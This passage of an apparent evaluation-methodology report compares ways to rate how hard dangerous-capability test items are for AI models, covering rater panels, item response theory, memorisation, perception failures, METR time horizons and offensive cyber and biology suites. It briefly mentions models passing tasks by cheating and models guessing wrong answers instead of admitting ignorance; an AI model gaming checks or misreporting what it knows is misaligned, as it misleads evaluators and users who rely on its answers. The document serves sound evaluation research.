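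Despite the shortage, twelve PhD scientists provided the human scores for TroubleshootingBench, and 36 virologists did so for VCT. Rating an item should take less time than answering it, so a developer who can find that many test-takers could probably recruit a panel of eight raters. Having the same person answer and rate the same items requires care, because someone who struggled with a question may rate it as more demanding.

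The specialists best qualified to understand a hazardous item may no longer notice the reasoning that a biology graduate would need. A panel of virologists could agree almost perfectly that a troubleshooting question is level 1, even though it would demand a higher level of reasoning from the graduate. Neither kappa nor generalizability analysis would detect this shared error, because both measure differences between raters. One remedy is to include a few people with the assumed solver's background, who could attempt the item, read the marking guide and describe which steps they had to work out.

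Secrecy makes the ratings harder to check. Developers keep some items private because they contain dangerous information, and others to keep them out of training data. Outside researchers then have to accept the developer's ratings, or at best see a summary. Secrecy also makes raters harder to train, since they learn the scale from worked examples. Harmless items with the same structure, such as the failed PCR run, could be used to train raters and to test their agreement publicly. Poor agreement on these items would be a clear warning about the secret ones, though good agreement would not prove that raters agree on both. Language models are also harder to use as raters, because a developer may not want to send private items to another company's system, and a model's safeguards may block them.

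Some panels will probably have only two or three members. When two raters disagree there is no majority, and the convention of choosing the higher level would push the ratings up. Three raters always have a majority on whether an item reaches level 3, but a vote of two to one is weak support. Suppose three people rate 100 items. They all agree that 40 items are at level 3 or above and that 30 are below it, but they split on the other 30. The share of items at level 3 or above could then be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the evaluator treats the split votes. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a single figure, and a fourth expert would be most useful for rating the 30 disputed items.

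## Why can a demanding task for a person be easy for a model?

A depth-of-knowledge level describes only the thinking that a task requires of a person, even if every rater agrees on the level. A model may reach the same answer differently. It may have read the solution during training, or it may write a short program that tries every possibility. It can also fail at something people do easily, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do. However, people and models tend to struggle with the same technical tests, so results from people are of some use.

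### Demand and difficulty among people

Demand does not reliably predict difficulty even when all the test-takers are people. In *Theoretical Complexity vs. Rasch Item Difficulty in Reading Tests*, Daftarifard and Lange (2009) analyzed more than 200 students' results on a reading test from the Iran University of Science and Technology. They assigned the items to five levels of thinking, from perception up to interpretation. The rank correlation between an item's level and its difficulty was 0.22 on one version of the test and 0.23 on a second, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated.

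Much of the mismatch came from interpretation, the top level. Average difficulty rose with level up to analysis, the fourth level, but interpretation questions were easier on average than those two levels below. For example, students found an interpretation question that asked them to choose the best title for a text much easier than one of the skimming questions.

*Content Dimension Analysis and Task Structure as Predictors of Item Difficulty* (2026), a study of electrical engineering at TU Dresden, tested a measure of how the steps of a task depend on one another. The measure counts how often a solver has to hold on to the result of one mental operation and use it in a different kind of operation. On eleven exam items that 196 students had answered, its rank correlation with difficulty was 0.74, compared with 0.46 for an index of content complexity and 0.80 for the two together. Because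 there were only eleven items, the 95% confidence interval around 0.74 is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers also applied both measures after the exam, when the difficulty of each item was already recorded.

Allen, Enright and Kim (1993), in *A Complexity Analysis of Items From a Survey of Academic Achievement*, used science educators' judgements to predict the difficulty of 44 life-science items from a national American survey. The average judgement explained 52% of the variation in actual difficulty. When they used separate features of the items instead of these overall judgements, the level of knowledge an item required was an important predictor of difficulty, but its cognitive demand was not.

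These figures measure different things. The educators estimated difficulty itself and could use anything they knew about pupils, including which topics schools tend to skip, while the engineering measure counts dependent steps. Their result looks similar to the engineering one because explaining 52% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72. The five reading levels and the life-science study's ratings of cognitive demand are the measures most like a depth-of-knowledge level, and they predicted difficulty worst.

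One reason is that four or five levels are too few to separate similar items. Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák, in *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, point out that scales like Webb's do not distinguish between linear equations that may differ a great deal. They also note that complexity and difficulty can diverge in programming exercises. An exercise that uses only a few simple concepts may be hard to answer, while one with advanced concepts may be easy because its structure reveals the answer. In their account, difficulty depends strongly on who is taking the test, and complexity only weakly.

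### How one set of items can have two orders of difficulty

Item response theory, a standard way to analyse test results, puts the test-taker and the item into one equation. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- **P** is the probability that a particular test-taker answers a particular item correctly.
- **θ** (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
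- **b** is the item's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
- **a** is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- **exp** is the exponential function.

A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. Daftarifard and Lange used the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which a is the same for every item.

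The depth-of-knowledge level does not appear in the equation. An analyst estimates b from the answers that people or models gave, so an item that many strong test-takers miss gets a high b whether it requires deep reasoning or only recall of an obscure fact.

If a is the same for every item, the equation also implies that all test-takers find the items difficult in the same order. A stronger test-taker has a better chance on every item, but every test-taker has a lower chance on items with a higher b. When people and models find different items hard, a single set of difficulties can't describe both groups. The analyst then has to estimate b separately for each group or estimate more than one ability for each test-taker, such as knowledge and vision.

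The table below is invented and gives each task a separate difficulty for each group. In this example, a is 1 and the typical member of each group has an ability of 0. The depth-of-knowledge levels are for an adult without specialist training.

| Item | DOK level | b for people | Typical person's chance | b for models | Typical model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the red chairs in a crowded photograph | 1 | −3 | 95% | 0 | 50% |
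| Explain an odd pattern in a shop's new sales figures | 3 | 1 | 27% | −1 | 73% |
| Solve a famous logic puzzle | 3 | 2 | 12% | −4 | 98% |
| Name the printer of an obscure seed catalogue from the 1890s | 1 | 4 | 2% | 1 | 27% |

People find the chairs easiest, then the sales figures, then the puzzle. The order is reversed for models. The catalogue is hardest for both people and models, although it is only level 1 on the depth-of-knowledge scale.

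### Recall in place of reasoning

A famous puzzle is easy for a model if the solution was in its training text. Gekker and colleagues raised this concern about hacking tasks. Outsiders can rarely check the training text, but test results offer some clues.

Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, suggest that breadth of reading matters. According to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, two groups of specialists scored 81% and 70% on questions in their own fields, while people with or working towards PhDs in other fields scored 22%. Models now do so well that Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, dropped the test from its main index in September because it no longer separated the best ones. A chemist answering a physics question must work out much of what a physicist already knows.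 A model has read about both subjects, so it may start with a specialist's knowledge in every field.

Another clue comes from rewording questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 18 to 21 models on each of six public benchmarks, typically with seven to ten wordings of each question. It sorted the questions by whether a model answered all, some or none of the wordings correctly. A model that answers one wording correctly but misses another may be relying on a remembered phrase, since both require the same thinking. But it may also have misread the question, and most of the models answered without reasoning at length first.

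Memorisation can't explain everything models do well. In November 2026 a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's new university entrance exam. According to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), the model answered all 74 correctly and estimated that it took less than five minutes. The reporter did not strictly control the conditions, and the model had probably seen many questions from earlier exams. But it is unlikely to have seen these questions in training, so it must have solved many by applying familiar methods to new problems, which students spend years learning to do.

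An evaluator who wants a level 3 item to test reasoning should therefore keep it private. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. Privacy makes a model less likely to have memorised a particular solution, though it may still have memorised a very similar one.

### Facts that few sources contain

Questions about rare facts are the clearest case of items that are undemanding but difficult. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark tests factual recall. When it came out in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the most accurate model at the time got 53% right, and that accuracy rose strongly with model size. This suggests the main limit was how much a model could store, because a model that has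 never learned an arbitrary fact can't work it out by thinking for longer.

The test also stays difficult partly because Artificial Analysis removed the questions models had mastered and added new ones in October 2026. A low score on the current version therefore does not mean that models are bad at recall in general. They do very well on many level 1 questions, including much of WMDP-Bio, the public set of biology questions.

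When a model does not know a fact, it can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 59% at maximum effort. In the firm's other results from autumn 2026, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

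Guessing can give models with the same knowledge different scores on multiple-choice questions. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on 59% of the remaining 40, or about 24 questions, and the other guesses on 4%, or about two. If the questions require a written answer and every guess is wrong, both models score 60%. If the questions have four options and the guesses are random, the first model gains about six points and the second gains less than one.

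The difference also matters to someone who relies on the answers. With written questions, the first model would give 84 answers, 24 of them wrong, and the second would give 62, two of them wrong. The scores would be equal and the questions would be level 1 in either case, but a novice who could not tell wrong answers from right ones would get much less reliable help from the first model.

### Why a recall test can track reasoning

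Scores on a test of recall can still follow a model's general ability closely. In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the research institute Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It used a version of item response theory that scores each model on several abilities, and found two main ones, which it calls general reasoning and safety.

Scores on WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. The correlation is negative because Ai2 counted refusing or failing to supply the dangerous knowledge as the desired response, so models that reasoned better tended to supply more of it. The correlation with safety was 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

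Ignoring the sign, WMDP scores correlated more strongly with general reasoning than scores on GPQA (0.81) or MATH, a set of mathematics problems (0.70), did. Developers who train larger models on more text improve knowledge and reasoning together, which is a more likely explanation than WMDP questions requiring more reasoning than mathematics problems. Reasoning may also help a model rule out wrong options. A correlation between scores can't separate these causes, so it can't show how much reasoning the questions require or replace a rater who reads them.

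For the models Ai2 studied, general ability would have predicted WMDP scores well, even though raters would probably put most of the biology questions at level 1. Those models all came out by March 2025, and newer ones could show a different pattern.

### Perception

People usually notice objects and positions in a picture without feeling that they are solving a problem. A rater can easily overlook this part of a task, and models sometimes fail at it.

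*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test of questions that people can answer with common sense or perception but models sometimes get wrong. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The Google researchers who wrote the questions kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question belongs to a family of four that differ in details such as wording or layout. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, and 316 of the questions include an image.

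The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. To pass a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question correctly on all four attempts. By this standard, these five models passed an average of 85.8% of the families. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models mostly failed at seeing rather than reasoning.

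Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, averaged 97.8%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the raters answered only the original question in each family. But they suggest that the best models are at least as accurate as one person on a typical question, although the questions they get wrong are still surprising.

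Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. If it had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 70% of the families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), but it passed 92.4%. Some questions must therefore be consistently harder for Astra than others, although people would consider nearly all of them easy. The researchers chose the questions because models had failed them, so the test can't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

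Two other studies compare people and models more directly and provide similar evidence. *StateSight* (2026) gave 30 adults and a group of models the same 60 items about spatial arrangements, and separated items that were difficult only for the models from those that were difficult for both groups. The models' most common error was perceiving or reconstructing the image wrongly, followed by faulty reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 questions that are easy for people, ranging from reading text in images to following objects, and also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

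These failures matter for dangerous-capability questions that include images, such as many of those in VCT, the virology test. A model might have all the knowledge needed to explain a failed experiment and still misread the picture of the result. In Webb's terms, the picture would be a source of challenge outside the skill the item is meant to measure. On the Korean exam, for example, the free version of Perplexity, an AI search tool, answered 71 of the 74 questions correctly. It left two blank because it could not recover a chart and a graph from the files, so those two questions did not test its mathematics or English.

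### Long tasks

A model can fail a long task even when every step is easy. A model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

Installing 60 programs from a manual is a level 1 task, but an agent that installs each one correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, will finish the whole job only 9% of the time. The same agent might have a 90% chance of solving a level 3 problem that takes a single step.

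An agent that notices its mistakes can finish far more often. If the 96% agent found and repaired three out of every four errors, it would finish 55% of the time. A person doing the same work would also make mistakes, but would probably notice if a program didn't start. Agents can run such checks too, so accuracy on single questions isn't enough to predict performance on long tasks.

The assumption of independent errors may also be wrong, as it was for Astra on Humanity's First Exam. If an agent makes most of its mistakes on one kind of step, it may finish one 60-step task every time and never finish another. Both tasks could be level 1, and the agent could have the same average accuracy per step across the two.

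### Tools

Tools can remove some of the thinking a task would otherwise require. Two probability questions in the Korean exam involved many possible combinations. A student has to find a way to count them without listing them all, which may be level 3 work. Claude wrote a short Python program that listed every possibility and checked its answers. Writing this program is closer to level 2 because the method is routine.

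A task that is demanding for a person working by hand can be easy for an agent with access to Python. A person with Python could do the task the same way, so this difference comes from the test conditions rather than from the model. If the agent has Python, the rater should assume that the human solver has it too. Otherwise, the level describes a harder task than the one the agent received.

The software around a model can also change its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a special layer of software. With the benchmark's standard software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The puzzles were the same both times, so a rater who looked only at them would have given them the same levels.

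Tools do not remove every obstacle. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models answering 387 visual tasks directly with the same models working in an agent loop, where they could take several steps. Most of the errors remained in the loop. Models misidentified an object, person or role in 147 cases, down from 181, and misread which way something faced in 93, down from 117. They mistook an overlap in a flat image for alignment in three dimensions almost as often as before, in 101 cases instead of 102.

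### Where people and models find the same tests hard

Despite the evidence so far, results from technical benchmarks suggest that human difficulty has some use in predicting how models will do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. The method works much like item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of AI progress, uses the same approach.

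General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this scale. Its researchers collected published human scores and treated each group of people as if it were another model. They removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, because these were deliberately easy for people or hard for models in a way that did not fit a single scale. On the remaining technical and scientific tests, the groups came out in the expected order:

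| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Educated people from outside the field | 1.54 |
| Specialists | 2.54 |
| Committees of specialists | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54 and GPT-5, the strongest model in that data, scored 2.81, though newer models are stronger. Both people and models landed at sensible positions on the same scale. If technical tests that are hard for people had been easy for models, and vice versa, the human groups would probably not have lined up so well.

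With all 38 benchmarks included, average people appeared more capable than specialists. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were difficult for models, and their scores earned a lot of credit on the scale. The specialists had mostly taken hard science tests. When the researchers filled some of the gaps by assuming that specialists would also do very well on the common-sense tests, most of the specialist groups moved back above average people. The problem therefore came partly from missing data and partly from differences between people and models.

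Even the technical result calls for some caution, because most human groups had only two to four scores and the researchers had already removed the tests that fitted worst. Their scale also compares whole benchmarks, and agreement between averages can hide disagreement about single items. In the ABC-Bench biology tasks, for example, human experts found the robot and screening tasks about equally hard, but the best models did far better on the robot task.

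For a dangerous-capability suite, human results are probably most useful for ranking broad groups of technical items from the same field and in the same format. They are less useful for comparing a written chemistry question with one about an image, or for predicting the result of a single task.

### Predicting a result from a level

An evaluator can use a task's depth-of-knowledge level to judge how much thinking a model might spare a novice. This holds even if the model only reproduced the answer from its training data, provided the novice's real problem is similar enough for the same answer to work.

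An evaluator can't use a depth-of-knowledge level to work out the probability that a model will succeed, or to tell reliably which of two items will be harder for a model. Models' past results on similar items are usually the best basis for these predictions. With Ai2's method, 79% of predictions about whether a model would get an unseen question right were correct. A simpler method, which assumed that a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, was correct 70% of the time. Ai2's estimates came from patterns in the models' answers and did not require anyone to rate the thinking involved.

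A prediction should also specify how many attempts a model gets, since a question's depth-of-knowledge level doesn't depend on that number. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, compared with 85.8% when every answer had to be right. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can recognise a working answer and try again, and the second to an agent that works without supervision and can't undo its mistakes.

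When a new item has no results yet, evaluators can learn more by changing one feature at a time. Suppose a museum volunteer has to explain why old maps are warping in a storeroom, using a month of temperature and humidity readings. In one version the readings are typed, and in another they are in a photograph of a handwritten chart. The volunteer can read both easily and both require the same reasoning, so both are level 3. If a model solves the typed version but fails the other, it has trouble reading the chart. An evaluator who used only the photograph might have concluded that the model could not diagnose the cause.

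## Is the time a person needs a better scale?

Human working time is a better scale than depth of knowledge for comparing long tasks and for tracking the progress of AI models. It has no upper limit, and many of its values come from watching people work. But it does not show what kind of thinking a task requires, and the evidence for it is weakest for tasks longer than a working day, for which Webb's scale also works poorly. The best-known task suite that uses it, from METR, has no biology tasks.

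### From human times to a horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people try each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time.
2. The model tries each task six times. Software marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check for runs that passed by cheating.
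3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon.

The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. If a fourth person gives up after eight hours, the task still counts as two hours long, because METR leaves out failed attempts.

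The curve is logistic, as in item response theory, with human time in place of the item's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula, which is equivalent to:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon. The term in the inner brackets is therefore 2, and P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%.

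| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over one minute. A single horizon therefore leaves out a lot about reliability. Another model with a four-hour horizon but a slope of 1.2 would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks but only 8% of sixteen-hour ones. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

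The horizon is also not the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What time adds to four levels

Time can separate tasks that share a level. AISI's 12-hour reverse-engineering challenge and its 20-hour company network task, The Last Ones, could both be level 4, but a time scale would place the network task well above the challenge and a month-long project higher still. METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

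A continuous scale also lets evaluators measure the rate of progress. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new suite, METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The estimate from the older suite was 165 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks affects the result, but both suites show rapid growth. An evaluator with only four levels could report that models now solve more level 4 tasks, but not how much longer those tasks have become.

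The unit is also easy to understand. A manager who has never heard of item response theory knows roughly what four hours of a programmer's work is. Measuring how long people take can also show that a task designer's estimate was wrong, whereas a depth-of-knowledge panel's rating can only be checked against another panel's.

### How good are the human times?

Many tasks have no reliable measured time. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the January suite have an expert's estimate instead, because METR could not obtain valid measurements or too few people succeeded. The share is much higher among long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times. The earlier suite had 14 tasks of that length, six of them with measured times, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number that had measured times.

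One likely reason is the amount of skilled work required. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, and four attempts at each of the 31 long tasks would take at least 992 hours. A depth-of-knowledge panel could rate all 31 in a small fraction of that time.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of people METR times as small and biased towards METR's own peers. METR says most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They may be faster than typical professionals, but they are slower than someone who already knows the project, so METR thinks its times probably overstate the time an expert would need in everyday work.

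*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. If all the human times were too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a four-hour horizon could be anything from 1 hour 45 minutes to just over nine hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the others.

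### The top of the suite

The scale has no fixed top, but any suite has a longest task. METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to locate the 50% point, and recent models fail very few. The results for Claude models show how quickly the estimates became uncertain:

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 58 minutes to 3 hours |
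| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first two estimates come from METR's January release. Lee (2026) gives the third in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and points out that the apparent acceleration with Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artefact.

METR (2026) described the January suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the top of the range, at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. When METR added that model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The stronger models released since then would be even harder to measure.

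METR released a new version in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

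These two tasks are a problem for a scale based on time alone. A person can score a short argument in well under an hour, far below the time horizons of recent models on software tasks. Webb's scale would not have predicted the failure either, but it would at least place the work at level 3, because the solver has to weigh reasons rather than follow a procedure.

METR (2026) has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which compares human and AI work by cost instead of time. This suits open-ended problems where a solver can always improve the result by spending more. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary agent runs, it estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. Like time, cost doesn't measure how demanding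 the thinking was, because an expensive improvement could come from one good idea or from many routine trials.

### Equal times, unequal difficulty

Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

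If every run had had a 50% chance of success, all six runs on a task would have given the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All the runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if success had depended only on the time a person needs and the runs had been independent. Something else about the tasks must affect whether a particular model can do them.

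This matters when someone can retry a task. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 88% of tasks. If a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, the figure is only about 63%. Retrying would help an attacker only with tasks in that last third.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the link between human time and difficulty for models is strong overall on METR's tasks, but that difficulty barely rises between two-minute tasks and 30-minute ones. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for this flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily beyond the longest tasks in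 the suite, which take about 30 hours.

Results from everyday work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks that the company's own staff give them. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures had been 23% and 13%. Success therefore falls with length, as METR's curve predicts. But it also varies widely with the type of work:

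| Type of work at OpenAI | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These categories are broad and may overlap with the narrower ones. The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Russian report adds that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

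Length could explain part of the variation, since checking on a training run may take less time than writing serving code, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, a fall from 79% to 25% corresponds to about four doublings in task length, so the coding tasks would have to be around 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks. Success rates don't follow Webb's levels neatly either. Analysis often requires level 3 reasoning, yet agents did better at it than at launching training runs, which is probably more routine.

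The October figures also suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's suite does. A logistic curve through the two length bands crosses 50% at a little over two hours, even though OpenAI's agents were newer than the models with horizons of 12 or 16 hours. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours.

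It is safer to conclude that a horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it than to conclude, as Naam does, that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about real work. METR's tasks are well specified, while a colleague's request may depend on last week's conversation. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. The time a task takes also depends on who does it. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need minutes for something that would take a newcomer hours.

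### Offensive cyber and biology

METR's headline horizon combines cybersecurity tasks with software and machine-learning ones, so it is not a measure of hacking ability. The people who attempted the cyber tasks also had less experience than those who attempted the software tasks. If this made them slower, the human times for the cyber tasks are longer than experts would need, which makes a model that solves those tasks look more capable.

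AISI's ranges are closer to a real attack, but the 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate. For a model with a true horizon of 20 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts 50% success on that range. If a person would really need only 10 hours, the prediction rises to 65%, and if they would need 40, it falls to 35%.

Results on one range, The Last Ones, can't establish a model's time horizon for offensive cyber work, because success on a single task depends heavily on whether that task happens to suit the model. At the same slope, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on that range would imply a horizon of about seven and a half hours, and the newer version's six would imply 32 hours. A reliable estimate would need many different targets with measured human times.

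METR found exponential trends similar to its software trend in other domains, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The time a task takes a person also does not always predict whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and that a later study by other researchers found the same for a broad range of workplace tasks. Without a strong relationship, a horizon means little, because a model with a longer one may be no better at long tasks. Human time would have to predict success strongly on a biology suite before anyone quoted a horizon from it.

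Biology also makes human time harder to define. A yeast culture that has to grow overnight may add 16 hours to an experiment but only ten minutes of work. METR's scale would have to count only the ten minutes, or a task would seem harder for an AI model just because yeast grows slowly. The wait still matters to a real project, since it limits how often someone can try again, but an evaluator should record it separately.

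Questions about rare facts would be harder to rate by time. In the tea plant example, a specialist names polyphenols in ten seconds and most biology graduates never find the answer. The geometric mean time of the successful attempts is ten seconds, so the question would look like one of the easiest in the suite. If the graduates could use a search engine, the time would mostly reflect how easy the fact is to find. The question's level 1 rating doesn't reflect the difficulty either, but it at least shows that the obstacle is knowledge.

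Times would also be unreliable when few people succeed. The experts in ABC-Bench mostly did badly within their five-hour limit, so a time based on the successful attempts would reflect only the fastest people. VCT and TroubleshootingBench provide human scores rather than times, so an evaluator would have to collect new data before adding those tests to a time scale.

### Using time and level together

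Time and depth of knowledge measure different properties of a task, so a suite's developer could record both. Each of the tasks below would take a new employee at a library about four hours, and each task's parts depend on one another, so people could not finish it sooner by sharing the work.

| Four-hour task | Level | Likely reason for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Move the catalogue to new software by following a manual | 1 | A slip in one of many steps |
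| Choose a suitable layout for the loan records and build it | 2 | A poor choice between known methods |
| Work out from the records why one branch loses so many books | 3 | Weak reasoning from the evidence |

A model's time horizon would predict the same success rate for all three tasks. An evaluator could not tell from the times alone whether a suite of four-hour tasks tested careful execution or reasoning, or from the levels alone whether the level 3 task took ten minutes or a week.

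The threshold should determine which people to time, just as it determines the assumed solver for a depth-of-knowledge rating. The professionals METR times suit a threshold about AI agents replacing skilled staff. For a threshold about novices, professionals' times would understate how much time a model could save. If a technician fixes an office network in 20 minutes and a newcomer needs six hours, a model that solves the problem saves the newcomer 18 times as much time as it saves the technician.

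Evaluators could also test whether levels improve the predictions. They would fit METR's curve once with human time alone and once with an extra term for tasks at level 3 or above, then compare the two on tasks left out of the fitting. Suppose the extra term lowered the log odds of success by 1, and a model had a four-hour horizon on routine tasks with a slope of 0.6. Its success on four-hour level 3 tasks would be 27%, and its level 3 horizon would be about 76 minutes, a difference that a single horizon would not show. If the extra term did not improve the predictions, evaluators could leave the levels out of forecasts and still use them to describe what the suite tests.

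METR publishes its run data, so most of what this test needs already exists. A panel would still have to rate the tasks, some of which are private, without seeing how models had performed on them. The main difficulty would be with the long tasks. If the 31 long tasks split evenly between routine and demanding work, each group would have only about 15, and most would have estimated rather than measured times. Many might also belong to the same families, and models tend to succeed or fail on a family's tasks together. The test could therefore detect only a large difference between the groups.

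## What do other difficulty ratings offer?

Unlike a depth-of-knowledge level, several other ratings estimate how hard a task will be, and some also show what makes it hard. Their main drawback is that they cover fewer kinds of task. SOLVE, the most detailed rating for cyber tests, applies only to finding and exploiting software flaws. ADeLe rates 18 demands across many subjects, but so far only for written questions.

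### SOLVE's four components

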